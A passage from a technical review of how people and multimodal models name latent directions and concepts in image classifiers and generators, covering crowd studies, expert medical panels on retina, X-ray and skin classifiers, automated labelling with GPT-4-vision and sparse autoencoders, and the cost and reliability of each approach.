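People also have to read the names, and *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* tested how many concepts they can handle, with 125 crowd workers in four groups. Three groups saw photographs of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, mostly ordinary objects such as "bed" or "lamp", and marked each concept as present or absent. Each concept had a weight for each of four kinds of scene. The screen added up the weights of the marked concepts to score each kind of scene, and the worker then chose the kind they thought the classifier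 had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example images for each kind of scene and no concepts.

The researchers used only photographs for which correct marks would lead to the classifier's prediction. A worker who recognised every concept would therefore have been right every time, while guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median seconds per image | Correct predictions |
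|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 | 63.6% |
| Example images | not asked | 11.6 | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column uses the scene that scores highest based on the worker's marks. Longer lists took more time and led people to miss more concepts in the picture, but they barely affected the predictions. Concepts also did not clearly beat plain examples, since the standard deviations in that column run from 22 to 30 percentage points and a lead of under five points could easily be chance.

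Going from 8 to 32 concepts added about 1.2 seconds for each extra concept. At that rate, checking a single image against names for all 6,048 channels would take one person about two hours.

The researchers recommend using at most 32 concepts, a limit based mostly on what people said they preferred. In the second part of the study, workers saw how many of the classifier's predictions could be explained with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts and picked the trade-off they liked best. Sixteen was the most popular choice, at 33%, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers acknowledge that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. But a lamp is easier to spot than slightly thicker eyebrows, so people could tire of named latent changes sooner.

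Ten names are comfortably within the limit, but forty exceed it. Automatic labels for thousands of features would exceed it too, however little work they took to produce, unless something selected the few a reader needs.

### Fifteen changes for an expert panel

The $12 wage is for naming that anyone can do. In medicine, a crowd worker may see that something in a retina has changed without knowing that it is a vein, or that a widened vein means something different from a widened artery.

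Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to eight classifiers that take photographs of the retina, photographs of the front of the eye, or chest X-rays. Doctors already use such images for some of the tasks, such as finding cataracts, but not for others, such as telling from a retinal photograph whether someone smokes.

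The StyleSpace of these generators had 5,952 coordinates. Lang and colleagues dropped the 2,048 in the first two layers, which tended to make coarse and often unrealistic changes. They moved each remaining coordinate up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 test images, and kept it if the classifier's output shifted by more than 0.15, in a consistent direction, for enough of the images. They set the required share of images by hand for each classifier, usually at around 10% of each class, and aimed for about ten coordinates.

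In total, 42 coordinates passed across the eight classifiers. The panel didn't have time to discuss them all, so one expert for each kind of image chose a smaller set. The table lists the changes the panel discussed, each in the direction that raises the classifier's score for the task.

| Task | Passed | Discussed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor blood sugar control | 3 | 2 | Thinner pale ring around the cornea; paler eyelid margin |
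| Low haemoglobin | 5 | 2 | Fainter vessels on the white of the eye; thicker eyeliner |
| Cataract | 4 | 2 | Spokes in the lens; dimmer red reflection from the retina |
| High blood pressure | 4 | 1 | Narrower retinal arteries |
| Smoking | 3 | 1 | Wider retinal veins |
| Male sex | 6 | 1 | More visible vessels in the layer behind the retina |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | 8 | 3 | Larger left side of the heart; wider centre of the upper chest; darker image |
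| Black race | 9 | 3 | More conspicuous bones; smaller upper lungs; lower collarbones |

The chest X-ray panel had seven members: a radiologist, two machine-learning engineers, two social or health-services epidemiologists, a specialist in human–computer interaction, and a scientist with experience across medical fields. The eye panel had two ophthalmologists in place of the radiologist. For each change, members saw five animated examples and the effect on the classifier's score. The clinicians described what had changed, and the social scientists commented. Everyone then reviewed the notes and searched the literature separately before a joint discussion.

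The published studies don't record how many hours this took. If every member spent half an hour on each of the 15 changes, at an assumed $150 an hour, the total would be 57 hours and $8,550. That is $570 per change, compared with $5 in the crowd example. Discussing all 42 would have taken about 160 hours. The money pays for much more than a name, but the higher cost helps explain why a list of three to nine coordinates per classifier was still too long.

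Scarce expert time also affects how far readers can trust the names. Only one of the seven people on the panel that looked at the X-rays was a radiologist, so the anatomical names for those images depend heavily on one person, like the labels that researchers gave to directions in GANSpace. Lang and colleagues report that the panels generally reached agreement by discussion, which isn't the same as several people independently choosing the same name.

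One of the names also shows how easily people can confuse the direction of a change. The detailed results describe the darker X-rays as "over-exposed", while the abstract attributes the same classifier's response to "underexposure". A reader who saw only the abstract would look for the opposite fault in the images. "Darker image" would have been a safer name, because anyone can check it against the picture.

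### Known signs, eyeliner and a surprising ring

According to the panels' notes, seven of the 15 changes match signs that doctors already associate with the condition, including the cataract spokes, the narrowed arteries and the enlarged heart. These serve as positive controls. If StylEx had failed to find spokes for a cataract classifier, there would be little reason to believe its more surprising results.

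The experts chose the 15 changes for being clear, physiologically plausible and distinct from one another. Seven out of 15 is therefore probably higher than the share of all 42 changes that matched known signs. The plausibility rule could also have removed a real effect that no expert had thought of, which is what researchers looking for new medical knowledge hope to find.

The eyeliner is an example of confounding, where a feature and a condition occur together because both are linked to something else. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and women are more likely to wear eyeliner. To look for such links, Lang and colleagues trained most of their classifiers to predict sex and whether the patient was over 60, as well as the main task. They selected coordinates by their effect on the main output, then measured how the same coordinates changed the other outputs. Thicker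 eyeliner raised the scores for both "female" and low haemoglobin, which supports the panel's explanation.

This check covers only the variables that someone thought to include. The classifier for abnormal X-rays had no extra outputs, and the radiologist identified its response to darker images from knowing how hospitals take X-rays. Staff often use a portable machine at the bedside for patients too ill to stand, and those images vary more in exposure. A classifier could learn to associate dark images with illness. Lang and colleagues suggest training separate classifiers for the two kinds of X-ray, a remedy that depends on knowing why some images are darker.

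Experts can also be persuasive when they are wrong. A pale ring around the cornea becomes more common with age, and blood sugar control tends to worsen with age. So before they knew the direction of the effect, the medical experts expected a thicker ring to raise the score for poor control, but it lowered the score. Researchers who knew the dataset then pointed out that it came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which referred its sickest patients elsewhere. The older patients who remained were healthier than average, and plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age were consistent with this explanation.

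In this case the data supported the second explanation, but the first had sounded just as reasonable. A panel that had seen the expected direction might have stopped looking for other explanations. This is a good reason to ask experts for a prediction before showing them the score, even if they later need the score to interpret the result.

Three changes remained open questions. The panel suggested that the paler eyelid margin might reflect disease of the oil glands in the eyelid, which is more common in people with diabetes. This hypothesis still needs to be tested in a new study, and it comes from a fairly weak classifier, which scores a patient with poor control above one without only about 70% of the time. The change in vessels linked to male sex contradicted earlier research, so the panel suspected differences in short-sightedness or pigment within the dataset. It also declined to attribute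 the more conspicuous bones to a biological difference between races, since environment, nutrition and other unmeasured factors could affect bone density.

Other changes never got a usable name. Lang and colleagues report that the experts could sometimes see a subtle change in the animations but couldn't clearly describe or explain it.

### Two dermatologists and five skin classifiers

StyleGAN models work best on standardised images, but ordinary photographs of skin vary in background, distance and lighting. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used a different generator to study five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two of the classifiers came from smartphone apps.

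For each photograph, the generator produced one version that the classifier scored as benign and another that it scored as malignant. Several things can differ between the two versions because they weren't made by changing a single coordinate. The annotators therefore had to list every difference they saw instead of giving one name.

Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, did this independently. They didn't know which version the classifier had classified as malignant or which of the five classifiers was involved. For the first 100 pairs, they described each difference in free text and recorded which image showed more of it. The researchers then grouped similar phrases into a menu, so that "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" became one entry. To save time on the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose from the menu, but they could still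 type something new.

The study used 192 photographs and five classifiers, which makes 960 pairs. A set of twenty pairs took about half an hour, so each of the two dermatologists needed roughly 24 hours, or 48 in total. At the same assumed $150 an hour, the annotation would cost $7,200, or $1,440 per classifier. This excludes the earlier step in which dermatologists rejected images with visible flaws.

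The dermatologists recorded darker pigment in the lesion in most pairs, and it was the most common difference for every classifier. It usually raised the melanoma score, as it would raise a doctor's suspicion. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment patterns, more colours or a blue-white veil over the lesion, all of which dermatologists use as warning signs. But the pairs also differed in hair and in the texture and pinkness of the surrounding skin, and the researchers found no dermatological literature that treats these as common diagnostic signs.

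Someone without medical training might write "redder" for several changes that the dermatologists distinguished: inflamed skin, small visible blood vessels, and a pink tint that often covered the whole image evenly. The even tint suggested an effect of the camera or lighting rather than a feature of the patient. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), DeGrave describes the effects of lighting and colour balance as "spurious associations" that should have no influence in a clinic.

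The tint was also easy to test without the generator. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of 20,260 real skin images and reran all five classifiers. Pinker images got more benign scores from the DeepDerm classifier and more malignant scores from the Scanoma app, which matched the dermatologists' notes. This is much stronger evidence than the annotations alone. The researchers couldn't test most of the other names this way, because no reliable tool adds an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else.

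The recolouring test also gives a reason not to rank properties by how often annotators mention them. The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for a classifier called SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but recolouring changed DeepDerm's score the most, lowering it by 0.17. A difference can appear in many pairs because it is easy to draw or see.

### Did the dermatologists agree?

The agreement scores in the study compare each dermatologist with a classifier on which image looked more like melanoma. Agreement was generally better than chance, though it was negative for one classifier, ModelDerm, on images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for skin). ModelDerm had never trained on such images. The scores don't measure whether two experts give the same change the same name.

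The method of counting hides any disagreement between them. For a given classifier, property and direction, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{e=1}^{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{e,i}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $s_{e,i}$ is 1 if dermatologist $e$ recorded the property in pair $i$, and 0 otherwise. If both dermatologists record "more skin grooves" in the same 20 pairs out of 100, the score is 0.2. If one records it in 40 pairs and the other never does, the score is also 0.2. The first result would be good evidence that the grooves had changed, while the second might reflect one person's habits.

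A third or fourth dermatologist would help, but each would add another 24 hours of work. It would take less time to have several experts annotate the same small sample before one or two people did the rest. Fifty pairs would take each expert an hour and a quarter and would be enough to estimate roughly how much they agree.

Another way to save expert time is to ask for examples instead of names. Vats, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating clinical diversity and plausibility of synthetic capsule endoscopic images*, trained a StyleGAN2 on pictures from a swallowed camera. They note that medicine largely lacks the ready-made attribute detectors that can label directions in everyday photographs. Instead, an expert chose generated images that were typical of conditions such as ulcers and polyps. The researchers classed a direction as related to disease if pictures along it fell close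 to these examples, and treated the other directions as mostly changes in debris, camera or viewpoint.

This needs far fewer judgements than naming every direction. But closeness to a picture of an ulcer doesn't show that only the ulcer is changing, so someone would still have to look at the directions that matter. Eight specialists judged the results for realism, and seven of them could not tell generated images from real ones better than chance. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (2026) also tested whether medical students and doctors could tell edited X-rays from real ones. Realism is useful because an expert can't sensibly interpret impossible anatomy, but a realistic picture can still combine several changes.

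### What experts can report besides a name

The strongest case for keeping people involved is that they can do more than supply labels. A dermatologist can reject an image because the generator has spoiled it, and DeGrave and colleagues removed another 4% of images for this reason after the first screening. A radiologist can recognise a sign of the bedside machine. Experts can also say that they see a change but can't explain it, so researchers know not to name it confidently in the report.

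Experts can also judge whether a mistake is understandable. In one case, Scanoma scored a benign lesion as melanoma because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the research team said they would have taken a biopsy too. In another case, smoother surrounding skin contributed to the wrong answer, which is harder to defend. The names in both explanations are accurate, but only someone who knows the field can tell which explanation should worry a developer.

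Some limits remain even when experts have plenty of time. DeGrave and colleagues found that malignant versions often had darker background skin, but the dermatologists couldn't tell from the pairs whether this meant a darker skin tone, poor lighting or both. Either would be a concern, because a classifier that scores darker skin as more malignant could treat patients unequally, and cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately. Telling the two apart would require photographs of the same people under different lighting.

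Even experts may be unable to see other features. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) discusses evidence that classifiers use image properties that people struggle to recognise. For example, classifiers can predict a patient's sex from an image of the retina, and a follow-up study with hand-designed features could explain only part of their accuracy. It isn't clear whether doctors could learn to see the remaining patterns with practice, or whether those patterns are too faint for anyone to notice.

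## Can a multimodal model name the changes instead?

A multimodal model, meaning a language model that also takes images as input, can name a traversal in seconds and repeat the work whenever someone retrains the generator. Zhu and colleagues tried this in 2024 on small VAEs they had trained on 3D Shapes, dSprites and MNIST. They believed they were the first to use such a model to explain latent coordinates.

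### Asking the same question several times

Their method handles one coordinate at a time:

1. Generate the coordinate's strip of eleven images.
2. Show the strip to GPT-4-vision, an OpenAI model of the time, with a prompt asking what the coordinate controls and how it changes.
3. Ask again until there are $n$ answers. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
4. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar each pair of lists is. The average is the certainty score.
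5. If the score is at least 0.7434, return the answer that is most similar to the others. If it is lower, return "no clear explanation".

The idea is that an obvious change should produce similar answers, while a muddled strip should produce answers that disagree. For answers $r_1$ to $r_n$, the score is

$$\text{certainty} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \text{sim}(r_i, r_j)$$

Suppose a strip shows a wall turning and the model gives three answers: "the wall rotates" (A), "the wall turns to the left" (B) and "the angle of the room changes" (C). Suppose also that the similarities are 0.9 for A and B, 0.8 for A and C, and 0.7 for B and C. The certainty score is their average, 0.8, which is above the threshold. The method returns "the wall rotates" because A has the highest average similarity to the other two answers, 0.85, compared with 0.80 for B and 0.75 for C.

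Now suppose C had been "the background gets darker", with similarities of 0.4 to A and 0.5 to B. The average would drop to 0.6 and the method would return "no clear explanation", even though two of the three answers were right.

The formula printed in the 2024 paper divides by $n(n-1)/2$ although its sum counts every pair twice, which doubles the score. With that formula, the second example would score 1.2 and pass. The divisor is probably a misprint, since the text describes the score as an average and the later LatentExplainer paper divides by $n(n-1)$. Reusing the threshold of 0.7434 requires knowing which divisor produced it.

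### What the AUC of 0.969 measures

Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold by having a person mark whether each strip showed a clear pattern. They report an AUC of 0.9694 for telling clear strips from unclear ones, with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.9388. Three datasets, three VAEs and six coordinates make 54 strips, and the published figures fit a split of 49 clear and 5 unclear. If that was the split, 46 of the 49 clear strips passed the threshold and none of the 5 unclear ones did.

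An AUC is usually the chance that a randomly chosen clear strip scores higher than a randomly chosen unclear one. Zhu and colleagues instead calculated an AUC for each possible threshold and kept the highest. Their figure equals the average of the two success rates at that threshold:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{46}{49} + \frac{5}{5}\right) = 0.969$$

If a single unclear strip had passed, the result would have been 0.869. The researchers chose the threshold on the same strips they used to test it, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. When they compared the answers by shared word sequences instead of meaning, the AUC was only 0.69, which is consistent with a threshold that let three of the five unclear strips through.

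A high AUC means the score can detect whether a strip has a pattern, but the model may still name the pattern incorrectly. For the coordinate that turned the wall in the paper's 3D Shapes example, GPT-4-vision's answers were similar enough to pass the threshold, but the name it returned was "background colour". The AUC still counts this coordinate as a success because a person could see a clear pattern and the method gave an answer.

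### Colour, size and position

That mistake was typical. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4-vision tended to mistake other changes for changes in colour, and that it was not sensitive to scale, position or orientation. This bias does less harm on 3D Shapes, where three of the six factors are colours, than on dSprites, where every shape is white and four of the five factors that vary are scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position.

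When a coordinate mixed several factors, the model typically named only one. People do the same when researchers ask them for the single most prominent change. The omitted factor may be the one that changed the classifier's score. The filter helps somewhat, because answers about mixed coordinates tended to vary more and so had lower certainty scores.

Three other models did worse, at least according to the researchers' reading of the answers. Google's Bard named the wrong coordinate or pattern in some cases. LLaVA-1.5 described the pictures without saying what the coordinate controlled, and InstructBLIP often repeated the prompt. But the automatic scores, which compare each answer with four descriptions written by two annotators, hardly reflect these differences. These are the results for the β-TCVAE trained on MNIST, where ROUGE-L and METEOR are further measures of how closely the wording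 matches:

| Measure | GPT-4-vision | Bard | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.099 | 0.000 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.245 | 0.197 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.287 | 0.237 |
| BERTScore | 0.863 | 0.857 | 0.864 | 0.836 |

LLaVA-1.5 has the best score on three of the four measures, but Zhu and colleagues say that only GPT-4-vision could accurately recognise the digits and explain how they changed. If they are right, the scores are a poor guide to whether a model has named a change correctly.

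### Turning assumptions into prompts

A researcher often knows something about a generator that the strip doesn't show, such as that its training encouraged separate coordinates. In *LatentExplainer*, which they revised in 2025, Zhu and colleagues give the multimodal model this information as part of the question. They start from a formula for the assumption. For disentanglement, it is

$$p(z_i \mid z_{i'} = \alpha) = p(z_i \mid z_{i'} = \beta), \quad i \neq i', \; \alpha \neq \beta$$

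In words, coordinate $i$ should behave the same way whatever value another coordinate has. A language model translates the formula into a prompt using worked examples and a small dictionary, which translates the probability term as "pattern of change" and the equals sign as "same". The prompt includes a statement that two rows of images show the same pattern of change despite other variations, and an instruction to describe that pattern in one sentence or answer "No clear explanation". A coding agent, a language model that writes and tests programs, then adapts the generator's code to produce the two rows.

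Suppose one row shows a ball growing in front of a red wall and the other shows the same thing in front of a blue wall. The wall's color differs between the rows but not within them, so growth is the only change they share. A model given only the first row could more easily describe something particular to that scene instead.

The system has prompts for two other assumptions. One is that coordinates belong to groups and affect each other only within a group. The model then gets a third row, in which another coordinate from the same group has changed, with a note in the prompt that this row's pattern should be different. The other assumption is that some coordinates are tied to a known property, such as smiling.

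For GPT-4o on photographs of celebrities (the CelebA-HQ dataset), with a β-TCVAE as the generator, LatentExplainer raised BLEU from 11.1 to 29.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. Zhu and colleagues also tested the prompts and the certainty filter separately, in what researchers call an ablation. These are the BLEU scores for the β-TCVAEs:

| GPT-4o with | CelebA-HQ | 3D Shapes | dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|
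| A plain question | 11.09 | 5.51 | 0.00 |
| Certainty filter only | 6.14 | 5.41 | 0.00 |
| Assumption prompt only | 21.95 | 16.99 | 17.16 |
| Both | 29.93 | 25.40 | 12.55 |

The prompts account for most of the improvement. Without them, the filter had little effect or made the results worse, presumably because the most typical of several poor answers is still poor. Adding the filter to the prompts helped on faces and 3D Shapes but lowered the BLEU score on dSprites. The paper describes the prompts as the most important component throughout, but for a different VAE trained on 3D Shapes, with a known property, the filter alone scored higher (19.28) than the prompt alone (16.73).

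The assumption prompt also appears to help some multimodal models much more than others. On the same celebrity faces, the full system raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 9.54 to 12.73 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.00 to 2.19.

Stating the assumption as a fact is risky because a model told that both rows share a pattern may describe one that isn't there. β-TCVAE encourages disentanglement but doesn't guarantee it, and a coordinate can add wrinkles to an adult while doing almost nothing to a child. The case for the assumption is even weaker for the diffusion model in these experiments. Zhu and colleagues justify it on the grounds that the model adds its noise independently, but independent coordinates can still mix visible factors, as the rotation example showed.

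Another problem is that the prompts for known properties include the property's name. When the property was "smile", the model answered that the smile became more intense. That may well be correct, but a model could have guessed it from the prompt. Researchers who want to know what a coordinate does should keep such hints from the model, for the same reason they should keep a classifier's task from human annotators.

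### People are still the standard

Both systems still rely on people. Two annotators wrote the reference descriptions for the 2024 study, and three students wrote them for LatentExplainer. People also decided which strips had a clear pattern, and the researchers set both thresholds to match those decisions.

LatentExplainer's threshold is 0.2617, much lower than the earlier threshold of 0.7434. The paper prints certainty scores for 15 example explanations, ranging from 0.39 to 0.75, and only one would pass the earlier threshold. (All 15 would pass if the earlier scores really were doubled, because that threshold would then correspond to an average similarity of 0.37.) A researcher with a new generator or model would therefore need people to judge a new set of strips before relying on either threshold.

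The way LatentExplainer's threshold was chosen also makes it lenient. Zhu and colleagues picked the value with the highest Jaccard index, which is the number of clear coordinates accepted divided by the number that are clear, accepted or both. On the 54 strips of the earlier study, 49 of which were clear, accepting everything would score 49/54, or 0.91. Rejecting all five unclear strips along with five clear ones would score 44/49, or 0.90. With a threshold chosen this way, LatentExplainer may therefore name some patterns that people can't see.

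The BLEU scores are also hard to interpret because the students received the same prompts as the models. Most of the published explanations begin with a version of "The pattern of change is", and if the students began their sentences that way too, the shared words would raise the score. For example, "the pattern of change is the colour of the hair" scores 66 against a reference that has "size" in place of "colour". That is more than twice LatentExplainer's 29.9 on faces, even though the sentence names the wrong change. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from answering in the expected form.

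Consistent answers from one model don't solve this problem, since a model biased towards colour can give the same wrong answer every time. Asking several different models may not help much either. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 multimodal models on tasks that require visual intuition. On the median task that five or more models failed, 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. The share could be lower for ordinary traversals, since these tasks were difficult. But similar answers from two models are weaker evidence than similar answers from two observers who make different mistakes.

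In both studies, Zhu and colleagues also explained only the generator. They didn't select coordinates for their effect on a classifier, so it is unknown how well the method would name the channels that StylEx finds. Some of those channels change the eyebrows or the shape of the eyes, and the LatentExplainer paper lists intricate facial features, positions and orientations among the things GPT-4o could not identify.

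### Predicting or recreating the change

A good label should allow someone, or some other program, to predict what happens in new images. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use this idea to score labels for features inside vision networks. A sparse autoencoder supplies the features, each of which responds to some parts of an image and not to others. The test has four steps:

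1. Divide the images into patches and have a captioning model describe each patch.
2. Take five images to which the feature responds strongly. Give a language model the captions and the strength of the response to each patch, from 0 to 10, and ask what the patches with strong responses have in common.
3. Give a language model that label, along with captions from five other strongly responding images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the response to each patch.
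4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

Across four patches, a feature might respond with 10 to a dog's left ear, 8 to its right ear, 2 to its back and 0 to the sky. Given the label "ear", a model might predict 10, 10, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.97 with the actual responses. Given the label "dog", it might predict 10, 10, 10 and 0, and the correlation falls to 0.70. The test needs no human description of the feature, and it gives a lower score to a label that is too broad.

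Chiaburu and colleagues validated their score in a user study. They also compared it with standard measures of sparse autoencoders, such as how few features respond at once, and found that those measures did not correlate with the score or with one another. One weakness of the score is that the language model reads only captions, so a label based on the shape of an ear cannot score well if the captioning model leaves that shape out.

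The choice of test images also matters. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) criticise the common practice of checking a label only against the images that activate a neuron most strongly. If those images all show dogs on grass, "dog" seems a perfect label, even if the neuron ignores dogs indoors. The random images in Chiaburu and colleagues' test help, but ten images can easily miss such a case.

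Another way to test a label is to try to recreate the change from it, which should fail if the label merely sounds plausible. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies this test to neurons in the macaque visual cortex, using computer models that predict how the neurons respond. A program describes what excites and suppresses each neuron. An image generator then makes new pictures from the description, and the researchers check whether these produce the predicted response.

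Both tests could work for latent coordinates. In the first, a model would receive the label and two images made from a new base image, and would pick the one with the higher coordinate value. This would expose a wrong label, such as "background colour" for a coordinate that turns the wall. It probably wouldn't expose an incomplete one. If a coordinate adds glasses and lightens the skin, a model given only the label "glasses" could still choose correctly.

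The second test would be better at finding what a label leaves out. An image editor would add glasses to a face, and an encoder would convert the result back into latent coordinates. If glasses were the whole change, the coordinate labeled "glasses" should move about as far as it did in the traversal, and the others should hardly move. If it moved only halfway, the label would leave out part of the change. But errors in the editor or the encoder could produce the same result, so the researcher would have to measure those errors on known changes first.

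Research on language models gives a reason to be cautious about tests that use a second model. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, review the prediction test for neurons in text models. In the study that introduced the test, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. They add that a high score could reflect the predicting model's skill at matching patterns as well as the quality of the label. A low score can also be ambiguous, since the neuron may not respond to any single concept.

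### Seven dollars for 3,103 labels

The advantage of automatic naming is clearest when there are thousands of things to name. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on the internal values that CLIP computes from photographs. They kept 3,103 features, dropping those that responded to too many images and those whose response never exceeded 0.5, because the weaker ones didn't seem to represent clear concepts.

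For each remaining feature, GPT-4o received the five images with the strongest responses, with the irrelevant regions masked out, and gave a label of two or three words. The labels cost about $7 in total, or 0.2 cents each. At that rate, labeling all 6,048 picture-building channels of a StyleGAN2 face generator would cost about $14, compared with an estimated $30,240 for crowd workers. Labeling traversals would require more images. Five answers for each channel, each based on five strips of eleven images, would cost perhaps 55 times as much, but the total would still be only about $750.

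Choi and Lim checked the labels by having a second model, LLaVA-NeXT, name the same features. The average similarity between the two sets of labels was 0.754 by one measure and 0.862 by another, which they describe as strong agreement. The agreement looks weaker in their examples, because labels with different meanings still score high. By the second measure, "textured" and "knitted fringe" score 0.81, and "vehicles" and "convertible cars" score 0.88. A reader would also need to know how similar the labels of two unrelated features are, since short descriptions of photographs may all score fairly high.

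Choi and Lim have better evidence for the features than for GPT-4o's labels. Using datasets with known attributes, they picked the feature that best matched each attribute and tested it on new images. The features had an average precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.74, compared with 0.68 and 0.59 for a method based on LLaVA-NeXT's captions. This shows that many features track recognisable things, but the test used the known attributes instead of GPT-4o's labels, so it doesn't show that those labels are right. Choi and Lim don't use the labels to analyse biased datasets either, and provide them only to help people read the results.

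*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a newer model, GPT-5.5, for similar labelling. GPT-5.5 describes what the 25 images with the strongest responses have in common, and these descriptions are then used to explain why an image is unusual for a classifier. Using 25 images instead of five makes it less likely that they share a feature by chance, but they all still come from the top of the response range, a practice Oikarinen and colleagues warn about.

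Checking labels properly costs far more than producing them. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three crowd workers judge every image in a dataset would cost about $600 for a single label. They cut the cost of one study from $108,000 to $720, or about $4 per label, by choosing the most informative images and combining the workers' answers statistically. At that price, checking all 3,103 of ConceptScope's labels would cost roughly $12,400.

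Human checks are also noisy. The crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If lizards appear in 100 of 10,000 photographs, a worker with that error rate would mark 87 of them, but also 1,287 photographs without lizards. With the improved procedure, Oikarinen and colleagues compared several labelling methods for two vision models. The best method describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts "dog" and two parts "cat". It beat recent methods in which a language model writes the description.

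### Where a label stops applying

A label based on a few examples can be right about those and wrong about others. The most careful recent test of this, Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), studied the language model Gemma 3 rather than an image model. Karne looked at features that responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and so seemed to track meaning. Karne then checked whether the same features responded to the sentence in Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets.

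In the deepest layer tested, the features missed 7.3% of reworded English sentences and 15.4% of Russian ones. They missed 25.6% in Serbian Latin and 34.6% in Serbian Cyrillic, although the two Serbian versions have the same words. A reader couldn't predict these differences from a label such as "political leaders". The selection of features favours English and Russian, so the gap between those languages and Serbian may be exaggerated, but the selection can't explain the gap between the two alphabets.

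This is probably because the model had much less Serbian text to learn from, especially in Cyrillic. Names for latent coordinates could fail in a similar way on darker faces, which StyleGAN2 seldom generates. I am inferring this from text to images, but it would be easy to test by choosing base images from groups that are rare in the training data.

A second study of language models used a method closer to a traversal. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) had a model answer the same prompt 30 times and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which its internal values varied. They then shifted those values both ways along each direction. Another language model compared the two resulting texts and named the difference, for example as "formality". In their best model, 72.8% of the directions matched a stylistic control that people had asked for before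 seeing the results. When people rated the names against the texts, 75.6% of the ratings were "mostly accurate" or better.

The annotators' requests agreed with one another only 47.2% of the time, which shows how hard it is to use human words as the standard when people want different things. It doesn't show that the automatic names are better than people's, because a name counted as a match if it resembled a request from any of the eight annotators. Results also varied widely between models. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% of the directions matched a request, because the largest differences were in the structure of the text rather than its style. A better labelling model wouldn't fix that, just as it wouldn't separate two factors that a generator has mixed.

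### How reliable are current models on simple images?

GPT-4-vision and GPT-4o are old by late 2026 standards, and there seems to be no published replication of either of Zhu and colleagues' studies with newer models. The best available evidence on newer models comes from general vision tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model has to look at a picture of a group of coffee mugs and count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts.

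The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model succeeded on a family only if it was consistently right across repeated attempts at all four. The five best models succeeded on an average of 85.8% of families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers by all the models, and more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of five models had already got wrong, so errors should be rarer on a random sample of easy questions.

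These results suggest that a current model would correctly name many simple traversals that GPT-4-vision failed to name. They also support repeating the question and trying it with different base images, because a model can answer one version of a question and fail on a close variant. However, the results may not carry over to subtle changes, since noticing a jaw narrowing slightly over eleven pictures is a different task from counting mugs.

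Tests of finer perception give less favourable results. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which contains 2,876 questions in seven categories, from reading text to tracking objects, found consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, 53% of failures were errors of perception, such as misjudging scale, spatial alignment or the direction that something faces. Another 41% were wrong inferences about things the image only implies, and 5% came from abstract reasoning. Models thus still struggle with the properties that GPT-4-vision handled poorly in 2024, at least on tasks chosen to be difficult.

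A direct test would take little effort and could avoid human descriptions. The 3D Shapes dataset contains every combination of its six factors, so a researcher can assemble a strip in which only the orientation changes, without training a generator, and know the correct name in advance. The same dataset can supply strips in which two factors change together, to test whether the model names both, and strips of identical images, to test whether it names a change where there is none. These tests would show whether the old bias towards colour has gone, but not how well models name the subtle changes in faces, leaves and retinas.

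## Can an explanation start from words and skip the naming?

Multimodal models that describe traversals can name a coordinate only after a search has found it. Researchers can instead start with a list of concepts, use an image editor to add each one to a set of test images, and record how the classifier's output changes. If adding glasses changes an age classifier's output to "older", no annotator has to name what was changed in the images, because "glasses" was already on the list.

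### Searching a list of attributes

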